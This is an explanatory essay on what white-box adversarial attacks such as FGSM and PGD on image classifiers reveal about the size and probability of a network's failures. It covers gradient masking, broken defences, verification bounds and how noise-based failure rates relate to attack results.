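# What a successful white-box attack shows about the size and probability of a neural network's failures

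## What a white-box attack reports and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label for it. These networks make mistakes on blurred or unusual pictures, but they can also mislabel a photograph they previously labeled correctly after someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, and the network often gives it the wrong label with high confidence. A white-box attack is a search for an adversarial example by someone with full access to the network, including its parameters. The attacker can calculate how the output responds to each pixel and use these derivatives (the gradient) to guide the search. An attacker without that access must use a black-box attack, which relies on the network's answers alone or on adversarial examples made for a similar network.

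Security is the obvious reason to run white-box attacks, since a real opponent might tamper with the input. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) describes a second use, as a stress test for safety in settings with no opponent. For example, a car's camera images get noisier at night, and compression and transmission corrupt them further, but nobody picks those disturbances to do harm. It is not obvious how much we can learn about them from a successful attack, and answering that requires distinguishing several quantities.

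### Margins and allowed changes

For each class it knows, a classifier computes one number, called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes the label. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, turn the logits into a single measure of how close a disturbed input z comes to an error. This is the margin score:

r(z) = (highest logit among the other classes) − (logit of the original class)

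Suppose a network gives a handwritten 3 a logit of 9 for "3", 6 for "8" and less for everything else. The margin score is 6 − 9 = −3. If a disturbance changes the logits to 7 for "3" and 7.5 for "8", the score rises to 0.5 and the label changes to "8". A score of zero or more counts as failure. Tit and colleagues define the original class as the label the network gave the undisturbed input, while *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the true label. The two definitions agree on every input that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance.

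Two norms are commonly used to measure how small a change to an image is. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel. The two can rank the same changes in opposite order. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, while turning one white pixel black gives 1 in both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such distance matches human perception perfectly, so the choice is partly a convention.

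The perturbation set contains every change to the input whose size, measured by a chosen norm, is at most ε and that leaves every pixel between 0 and 1. The adversarial set consists of the changes in the perturbation set that make the network misclassify the input. Adding any one of them to the clean input gives an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, such as "8" for the handwritten 3, which is at least as hard.

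### One step, then many

The simplest white-box attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, who named it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker first computes the loss L, the number that training tries to make small and that grows as the network loses confidence in the true class y. Backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel. The attacker throws away the size of each derivative, keeps its sign, and moves every pixel by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss:

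x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain why a method as crude as FGSM works. If there are n pixels and the weights have average magnitude m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by ε·m·n. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network, a deeper model, to 89.4%.

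For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, FGSM finds the most damaging allowed change exactly. A deep network bends. The gradient at the clean image describes the immediate surroundings of that image, and a full jump of ε may overshoot the place where the loss peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the many-step version, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard test. It starts at a random point inside the perturbation set and computes the gradient there. Each pixel then moves by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the accumulated change now breaks the limit, a projection Π brings it back inside. Under the L-infinity norm this means clipping each pixel's change to the range from −ε to ε; under L2 it means shrinking the whole change until its length is ε. In symbols,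 one round is

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_now, y)) )

and the attacker repeats it with a fresh gradient each time. On MNIST Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3, α = 0.01 and 40 rounds. Since a single climb can end on a low peak, a thorough attacker also restarts from other random points and counts the attack as successful if any run produces an error.

### What the score counts

For each test image, the attack either succeeds or fails. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images on which it succeeds. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and on which the attack fails. If you know the network's ordinary accuracy, you can calculate either number from the other. The figures below are for an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues hardened by training it on adversarial examples. The success rate is calculated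 from the accuracies they reported.

| Attack | Adversarial accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 98.8% | – |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 3.2% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 93.2% | 5.7% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 91.8% | 7.1% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% | 8.5% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% | 9.6% |

The network, the images and ε are the same in every row, so the success rate triples only because the attack's effort changes. The gap is wider on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where a hardened network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. An attack success rate is therefore a lower bound on the share of test images that have an adversarial example within ε, and the attack does not show how far that bound is below the true share.

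An attack's success rate is the share of images for which it found an allowed change that causes an error. Each of these images counts once, whether a tiny fraction of the allowed changes cause an error or nearly all of them do. A success rate of 9.6% therefore does not mean that 9.6% of the allowed changes to an image cause an error, or that the network will fail 9.6% of the time on noisy images.

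### Existence, size and probability

People often use the word "robustness" for three different questions about a single input: whether a failure exists, meaning that the adversarial set has at least one member; how large that set is; and how likely a random disturbance of the input is to cause a failure.

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, give size a simple measure, the adversarial density: the fraction of inputs around a given input that are adversarial examples. Probability needs one more ingredient, a noise distribution, which states how likely each disturbance is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define the failure probability as an integral over that distribution:

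P(failure) = ∫ 1[r(z) ≥ 0] p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the probability density of the disturbed input z. The bracketed term, the failure indicator, equals 1 where the margin score is zero or more and 0 elsewhere. The integral is therefore the total probability of the disturbed inputs that the network gets wrong. The probabilistic robustness is one minus this integral.

A network's failure probability is defined only for a specified noise distribution. If the noise is uniform over the perturbation set, the failure probability equals the adversarial density. Under any other noise the two can differ, because the noise may fall more or less often in the region where the failures lie. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of noise on a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. At a nominal noise radius of 0.12, the network kept the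 right label with an average probability of 47.07% under uniform noise and 30.6% under Gaussian noise.

We can picture the perturbation set as a disc of radius ε centred on the clean input. The network's decision boundary, the line where its label changes, might cross the disc near the edge, leaving a thin sliver of errors, or pass close to the centre, leaving nearly half the disc on the wrong side. A good attack succeeds in both cases, so both inputs count as broken and contribute zero to adversarial accuracy.

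In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2023) imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful perturbations around every input and leaves 1% for an attacker to find. Its worst-case accuracy is 0%, the same as an undefended network's, so researchers would usually call it broken. But if the remaining perturbations were as likely under some noise, on average, as the original set, the defence would have cut the probability of failure under that noise a hundredfold without changing the worst-case accuracy. Olivier and Raj call adversarial accuracy essential but incomplete, and propose a companion measure, adversarial sparsity, which reflects how hard it is to find harmful perturbations when the search is limited to part of the perturbation set.

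Measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example, instead of checking whether one lies within ε, improves the score less than it seems to. Baluta and colleagues sketch two classifiers around the same input. The first has its nearest error farther away, but it misclassifies most of the disc beyond that distance. The second has a nearer error but far fewer errors in total. Ranking by distance therefore makes the first classifier look safer, even though its errors are denser.

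Which ranking matters depends on who or what disturbs the input. An opponent who can run PGD may need only one reachable failure, however rare it is under noise. Webb and colleagues instead consider a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. They argue that perfect robustness is almost certainly unattainable there, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to deploy. The manufacturer needs evidence that the probability of failure is below some acceptable level, and knowing only that a counterexample exists doesn't provide it.

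### Three limits

Tit and colleagues, who went on to build an estimator for the failure probability, describe three limits of attacks. An attack may miss an adversarial example that exists. When it does find one, it is unclear whether that input is "unique, isolated, or an element of a big adversarial set". The search also ignores the statistical distribution of the noise, so it cannot give a failure probability, a point for which they cite Baluta and colleagues.

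PGD lacks this guarantee because it climbs the local slope of the loss, which can mislead it. Under gradient masking, for example, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients don't help the attack find them. The best evidence for optimism comes from Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that this did not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss, and 100,000 points sample a 784-dimensional space very sparsely.

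A successful attack outputs one point. The procedure does not test what happens if the last pixel's value moves back slightly, or if the direction of the whole change shifts by a few degrees. Rossolini similarly criticizes PGD and related attacks for not indicating whether the direction found leads to a broad failure region or "merely an isolated point". An investigator can examine the surrounding inputs in a further experiment.

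Leaving out noise is the most basic of these gaps because a better search can't close it. An attacker needs the network, the input, a norm and ε. Replacing the camera with one twice as noisy changes none of these, so the attack returns the same result, even though the failure probability may be much higher.

The linear model shows how much the effects of an attack and of random noise can differ. Suppose the weights of 784 pixels all have magnitude m, and an error requires the weighted sum to shift by 392·ε·m. FGSM can shift it by 784·ε·m, twice the amount required. If a coin flip instead decides whether each pixel changes by +ε or −ε, the contributions mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of 28·ε·m, so an error requires a shift of 14 standard deviations, which has a probability below one in 10^42. That figure should not be applied to real networks, because they are not linear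 and real noise is seldom a series of coin flips. But the example shows that an attack succeeding easily does not imply that noise of the same size is dangerous.

Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same cancellation when they tried random noise in place of adversarial training. A maxout network trained on images with a random ±ε added to each pixel misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise. A maxout network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%.

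## Evidence from attacks that fail: no guarantee of finding an adversarial example

When PGD finds no adversarial example near an image, either no allowed change alters the network's label, or some change does and the search missed it. The attack's output looks the same in both cases. Researchers proposing a defence have often taken a failed attack as evidence that the defence works, and others have then broken the defence with a better search.

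### How a gradient search goes wrong

A deep network's loss is non-convex in its input, so it can have many separate peaks with flat stretches between them, and PGD may end on a peak too low to change the label. It may also run out of steps while still climbing. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with unusually strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Against five steps of PGD, its adversarial accuracy was 7.11%, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without the penalty. Against 100 steps, its accuracy fell below 0.1%, so the penalty had slowed the attack without removing the adversarial examples.

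A very confident network causes a different problem, because its loss is almost zero. If only two classes are in contention, the loss and its gradient depend on the margin score r as follows:

L = ln(1 + eʳ)  and  ∇L = [eʳ / (1 + eʳ)] · ∇r

At r = −7.2 the loss is about 0.0007. At r = −18.7 it is about 8 in a billion, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 + eʳ to 1, so the computed loss is exactly zero. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient would not be a problem if it were accurate, but rounding errors make it inaccurate.

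The margin can grow without the network becoming safer. If you multiply every weight and bias in the last layer by ten, every logit becomes ten times larger, but every input keeps its label, so the set of adversarial examples stays the same. Yet the loss gradient becomes close to zero wherever the network is confidently right.

Lee and Chandrakasan saw this in a small CIFAR-10 network they trained without weight decay. They attacked it with FGSM at ε = 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The gap between the top two logits averaged 7.20 on images where the attack succeeded and 18.73 on images where it failed. The gradient's length averaged 2.07 where the attack succeeded and 0.034 where it failed.

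FGSM left this network with 14.04% accuracy. Lee and Chandrakasan then trained a second network with the same architecture and starting weights, this time with weight decay, and ran FGSM on it. The resulting images lowered the original network's accuracy to 13.22%, so an attack that didn't use the original network's gradients was more effective than one that did. The difference of 0.82 percentage points is a little small to support a diagnosis, but the result of their next fix is more convincing. They recomputed the gradient with the second most likely class as the label, which makes the loss large again, and reran FGSM on the images it had failed on. Accuracy dropped to 3.08%, so more than three quarters of those images did have an adversarial example within the same ε.

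Gradients are also unreliable where a network's response has corners. A ReLU, the most common unit in these networks, passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A unit that is off at the clean image therefore contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the perturbation would switch it on. In the same small network, FGSM switched 7.73% of the ReLUs. The effect on PGD, which takes smaller steps, was usually about one percentage point of accuracy or less. A defence that rounds pixel values disrupts gradients far more, because the gradient of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Randomness can also disrupt an attack. If a network resizes each image by a random amount before classifying it, a gradient computed for one size may be useless for the next.

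Sometimes the search finds an adversarial example but the software discards it. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point the search had visited, even if that point did not fool the network and an earlier one did. In one published evaluation, this happened on 23% of the images.

### Broken defences, 2018 to 2020

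Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, investigated how many published defences depended on gradient masking, which hides adversarial examples from an attack without removing them. They selected nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each defence's paper argued for white-box robustness without proving it. They attacked each defence within the limits set in its paper.

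Athalye and colleagues' main tool deals with parts of a defence that have no usable gradient. The attacker leaves the network unchanged in the forward pass, but replaces such a part with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If a defence cleans up an image and returns nearly the same image, the attacker can treat that step as leaving the image unchanged during the backward pass. Against defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

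Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. The attack in the original paper had lowered its accuracy to 50% at ε = 0.031, and the new attack lowered it to 0%. The paper proposing another defence, which randomly resized and padded images, had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". That attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

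Masking can also reverse the ranking of two defenses. Athalye and colleagues measured an accuracy of 47% for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on its own. Adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under the new attack, so adding the encoding had made the network worse.

Researchers responded by testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, although the researchers who proposed them had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

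Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, automated as much of the evaluation as they could. Their AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are fixed, so a researcher cannot weaken the test by choosing too few steps.

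AutoAttack became the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covered more than 120 defences and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack alongside its best-known accuracy. The second figure is needed because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find.

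### Testing the attack

Athalye and colleagues listed several results that are impossible, or nearly so, if an attack is working properly. A one-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Raising ε should raise the success rate, and with no limit on ε the attack should succeed every time, since the attacker could swap the picture for one of something else.

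Their remaining warning sign is the most relevant to the size of the adversarial set. If a gradient attack finds no errors, sampling 100,000 or more random points from the perturbation set should find none either. If sampling does find one, errors probably fill at least roughly 1/100,000 of the set, and the attack has missed them. So a failed attack does not even show that the adversarial set is small.

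Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into six automatic checks.

| Problem | The check raises an alarm when |
|---|---|
| No usable gradient | the gradient is zero or its computation fails |
| Noisy loss | the loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 |
| Lost success | the final point is harmless but an earlier one was adversarial |
| Too few steps | the last 10 steps account for 1% or more of the total improvement in the loss |
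| Wrong target | the example fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model |
| Stuck search | an attack with no size limit fails |

Pintor and colleagues tried the checks on seven published defences, using 100 test images for each. At least one check flagged a problem in every original evaluation. Repairing the evaluations lowered adversarial accuracies from between 32% and 95% to 9% or less. The checks flagged nothing for two further networks whose evaluations were already sound. They warn that, as with software testing, passing the checks rules out only known faults.

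### Bounds from above and below

True robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have no adversarial example. Adversarial accuracy also counts the images whose adversarial examples the attack missed, so it can overestimate true robust accuracy but can't underestimate it, provided that the attack stays within the allowed changes.

Putting an upper limit on the margin score requires a verifier, a program that tries to prove that every input in a region gets the same label. It starts with a range for each pixel and works out a range for each unit in turn. For example, if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y lies between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2x − y must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. If the final upper limit on the margin score is below zero, no allowed change can cause an error. The limits are usually too loose because the calculation ignores some of the ways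 units depend on one another. Better verifiers bound each unit with linear functions of the input and split a hard problem into cases, such as a particular ReLU being on or off.

Counting the correctly classified images with a completed proof gives the verified accuracy, and

verified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy.

The difference between the two ends is the share of images for which neither program got an answer. Lee and Chandrakasan compared the ends for four networks. For an MNIST network at ε = 0.4, the exact robust accuracy was 52.40%. Ordinary PGD with five random starts gave 54.96%, and their repaired version gave 54.09%, so the repaired attack still failed to find an existing adversarial example for 1.69% of the test images.

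Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, went further and planted adversarial examples designed to escape attacks. They trained 26 networks to misclassify chosen points near certain inputs, and used adversarial training to make the networks resist the examples that attacks could find nearby. They kept the error at each planted point small, because a large error made the point easier to find, and discarded any point that a stronger attack found. That left 206 hidden adversarial examples. These show that such examples can exist, but not that they are common, because Zhou and colleagues selected them for being hard to find.

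A verifier's lower bound holds only if its code is correct, and tests have found bugs in three well-known verifiers that led them to "prove" false claims. One of the three, Marabou, reported proofs for every case in a set of vision transformers in a 2023 competition, but the organizers later found those proofs invalid.

Even a correct verifier shows only whether an adversarial example exists. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) complain in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* that a single one-pixel change invalidates an entire region, however rare that change is.

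### Why proofs run out

A complete verifier always reaches an answer if it has enough time. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verification is NP-complete for ReLU networks. It therefore belongs to a large family of equally hard problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

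One of these puzzles is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C". You can turn it into a question about a network by giving each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The condition above becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − A − (1 − B) − C)

which is 1 if any of the three parts is true and 0 if all are false. Inputs such as A = 0.5 have to be ruled out, and ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) does this, because it is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. An input that satisfies every condition and leaves every such detector at zero solves the puzzle. A program that could always find this input, or prove that there is none, would therefore solve 3-SAT.

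*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organizers of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these verifiers, use networks built on this principle to check whether entrants' answers are right. The argument also applies to attacks. If a quick search such as PGD never missed an adversarial example in any ReLU network, it could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly.

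NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and real networks may be easier to verify. With every ReLU fixed as on or off, a network is linear and easy to check. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, and a verifier succeeds by ruling out most of them in large groups. This works less well as networks grow. For the 2025 competition, one team shrank its vision transformers to roughly 70,000 parameters and set ε at only 1/255. The team removed images that a simple verifier could already prove safe and images for which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found an adversarial example. Entrants had 100 seconds for each remaining image.

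Whether an input very close to the decision boundary counts as a counterexample can depend on how a particular computer rounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier contests let a counterexample break the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could then prove a network safe while another produced a counterexample, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on the input. They still accept an output that misses the threshold by up to 0.0001, but such a counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

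Bosman and colleagues measured how far apart proof and attack remain. For each image they looked for the largest ε at which a verifier could prove the label safe and the smallest at which it found an adversarial example. The distance between them is the verification gap. Each query had an hour. On twelve ordinary MNIST networks, time or memory ran out at a critical point for only 2.6% of the images. The harder networks went much worse:

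| Network | Training | Average gap in ε | Images with no answer at any ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 0.003 | 0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.053 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | ordinary | 0.007 | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.046 | 47.2% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | PGD, ε = 8/255 | 0.048 | 0% |

Most evaluations on CIFAR-10 use ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. The average gap for the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network is larger than that, even without counting the 47% of images with no answer. Bosman and colleagues used graphics cards with 11 gigabytes of memory, so better hardware would probably help. But adversarial training, which makes attacks fail more often, also made the proofs harder to finish, which is a problem for anyone who wants to confirm a defence.

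### How much of the gap have better attacks closed?

Much of this gap may be due to the verifiers. When proofs do finish, they can show that a careful attack gave a nearly correct estimate of robust accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, Lee and Chandrakasan report a verified accuracy of 22.40% and an adversarial accuracy of 22.86% under their repaired PGD, so the attack could have missed adversarial examples for less than half a percent of inputs. When Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences in 2018, they could not reduce the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had claimed for adversarial training.

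However, Lee and Chandrakasan's four networks came from a training method designed to make proofs succeed, so one would expect the bounds to meet on them. Their result does not carry over to a network on which the verifier times out.

Unusual defences are a harder test for automatic attacks. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's two versions of PGD on the seven defences whose evaluations they had repaired. One version uses the ordinary loss, and the other uses a loss based on differences between logits. The figures are adversarial accuracies.

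| Defence | Original evaluation | Automatic PGD, ordinary loss | Automatic PGD, logit loss | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack detector | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
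| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Running both versions helps. The enormous margins that distillation produces, described earlier, defeat the ordinary loss but not the logit loss. For four of the seven defences, at least one automatic version did about as well as the repaired attack. For JPEG compression, the better of the two left 51%, while an attack built for the defence left 1%. JPEG compression has no gradient, so the automatic attacks targeted the undefended network and relied on the examples carrying over. Pintor and colleagues did not run FAB or Square Attack in this comparison, and the full AutoAttack might have done better.

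Pintor and colleagues also ran the two automatic attacks on six well-regarded defences, most of them from RobustBench, and found no obvious masking. But when they removed the limit on ε, the attacks still failed on at least two of the ten images tried for each defence, and on all ten for one defence. Adversarial examples exist when any image is allowed, so the search was getting stuck. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems a fair criticism of the attacks. But they did not show that the missed examples lay within 8/255, so the published accuracies may still be close to the true values.

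Stronger attacks have therefore narrowed the gap most convincingly for adversarially trained networks with ordinary layers. A high adversarial accuracy is much less trustworthy for a new defence with an unusual component, especially if only its inventors have attacked it.

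## Theory: what one adversarial example implies about region size and probability

A successful attack produces one misclassified image. We can deduce some limited facts about the images around it mathematically, without querying the network again. To estimate a failure probability from that one example, we must also know or assume something about the shape of the region it belongs to.

### A ball around every error

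A network built from ordinary layers is continuous: a small enough change to the input changes the logits by as little as you like. Suppose the margin score at an adversarial example is 0.5, so that a wrong class leads the original class by half a point. A tiny further change can't wipe out that lead, so the network also misclassifies every input in some small ball around the example. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, uses the same fact in a general setting: the region where such a function is above zero is open, meaning that every point in it has a surrounding ball that also lies in it. (The argument fails for a defence that rounds its inputs, because rounding is not continuous.)

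The ball's radius is at least m/L, where m is the margin score at the example and L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most the margin score can change per unit of L2 distance. If m = 0.5 and L = 10, every input within 0.05 of the example is also an error.

Over real-valued inputs, then, an "isolated" adversarial example can only mean one in a very small region. But image files usually store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so two different images are at least 1/255, or about 0.004, apart. If m/L is smaller than that, the guaranteed ball contains no other storable image, and the example could be unique.

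The guarantee implies very little about volume. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. Halving the radius of a ball in 3,072 dimensions divides its volume by 2^3072, so an error ball with half the radius of an L2 perturbation ball fills 2^-3072 of it, or about 10^-925. To fill 1% of the perturbation ball, the error ball would need 99.85% of its radius.

No ball of errors centred on an adversarial example can give a much better lower bound on the failure probability, because it can't contain the clean image, which the network classifies correctly. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, such a ball can cover at most about 10^-192 of the perturbation ball, even if part of it lies outside. So continuity shows that the failure probability under uniform noise is above zero, but for practical purposes it shows nothing more. Continuity can't show whether the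 full region of errors is vastly larger than the guaranteed ball, though it may be.

### If the boundary is flat

The simplest shape to assume for the error region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. The errors of a two-class linear classifier have this shape. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses it to connect the distance to the nearest error with the probability of failure under Gaussian noise. This noise adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

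Let d be the L2 distance from the clean image to the boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, because sideways movement brings the image no closer to it. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The network fails when this number exceeds d, so the failure probability μ is

μ = Φ(−d/σ), or equivalently d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

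where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t.

Ford and colleagues give an example with noise of σ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 1%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise has a typical length of σ·√3072 = 5.54, because thousands of small changes add up. Random changes of that length cause an error 1% of the time, while a well-chosen change less than a twentieth as long is enough to cause one. In three dimensions, the typical noise length would be 0.17, and the attacker would have no such advantage.

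The formula can also be used to calculate the failure probability from the distance to the nearest error. If an attack finds that error at d = 0.5 and the boundary is flat, the failure probability is 2.3% under noise with σ = 0.25, 2.9 in ten million with σ = 0.1, and about 10^-23 with σ = 0.05. The attack's result is the same in all three cases.

### The same distance with other shapes

All of this assumes that the boundary is flat. The table varies only the shape of the error region, with the nearest error fixed at a distance of 0.5 and the noise at σ = 0.1, in 3,072 dimensions.

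| Error region | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| A ball of radius 0.25 | below 10^-3400 |
| A ball of radius 100 | about 4 × 10^-11 |
| A half-space | 2.9 × 10^-7 |
| Everything outside a ball of radius 100 that contains the clean image | about 2.6 × 10^-4 |
| Everything more than 0.5 from the clean image | almost 1 |

A search for the nearest error would return a distance of 0.5 in every row. The tiny ball is the kind of "pocket" that probing experiments look for. The two balls of radius 100 are a bigger problem for using the formula, because their boundaries bend so gently that they look flat on any plot a few units wide. But typical noise moves the image 5.54 sideways, and over that distance the boundary curves away or closer by about 0.15. That shift can lower the failure probability by a factor of several thousand or raise it by a factor of nearly a thousand.

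### Errors in noise imply nearby errors, but not the reverse

One theorem connects distance and probability without any assumption about shape. The classical isoperimetric problem asks which shape encloses a given area with the shortest fence, and the answer is a disc. The Gaussian version fixes the probability μ that noise lands in the error region and asks which region keeps noisy images as far from an error as possible. The answer is a half-space. For every region with the same μ,

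P(an error lies within distance t of a noisy image) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ).

With a failure probability of μ = 1% and noise of σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images have an error within an L2 distance of 0.23, and at least 99% have one within 0.47. This holds regardless of the network's architecture or training. Ford and colleagues point out that L2 robustness therefore requires a very low failure probability. At σ = 0.6, for example, the failure probability must be below 10^-15 for the median noisy image to be more than 5 units from an error.

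The theorem covers noisy images, not the clean image at the centre of the noise. Suppose the errors were all the images more than 5.7 from the clean image. At σ = 0.1, about 1% of noisy images would be errors and most noisy images would be close to one, but the clean image would be 5.7 away from the nearest error.

The theorem shows that frequent errors imply nearby ones, but a single adversarial example doesn't imply any particular failure rate. Even if PGD succeeded from every noisy image, the error regions it found might be so tiny and finely scattered that almost no noisy image falls inside one.

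The inequality can give an upper bound on the failure probability. If half of the noisy images had no error within 0.5, the failure probability at σ = 0.1 would be at most 2.9 in ten million. Applying this bound requires proof that those images have no error within that distance, which a failed attack does not provide.

### How flat are real boundaries?

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some networks were trained in the ordinary way, some were trained on images with Gaussian noise, and one CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error, then used PGD to look for the error nearest to the clean image. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network deviated from it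 the most, and its errors were farther away than its noise results implied.

They also ran 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies of every test image. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy image to an error was already close to the isoperimetric limit. A network near that limit can increase this distance only by making fewer errors in noise, which is mostly what adversarial training had done on CIFAR-10.

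Their pictures of the boundary give more direct evidence about the size of the region. Each one is a flat slice through image space that contains a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from PGD. In the two main examples, one from each dataset, the noise error and the PGD error lie in the same connected region, whose edge looks almost straight. Points that are connected within a slice are also connected in the full space, so in these two cases the attack found part of a region that random noise also hits.

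For another CIFAR-10 image, about 1.7% of noisy copies at σ = 0.05 caused an error. The formula then gives a distance of 0.106, and PGD found an error at 0.12. Ford and colleagues also averaged many of the noise errors. Most of the random changes cancelled, leaving an image only 0.33 from the clean one, and the network still misclassified it. One would expect this result if most of the errors lay behind a single flat boundary, but not if they lay in separate pockets.

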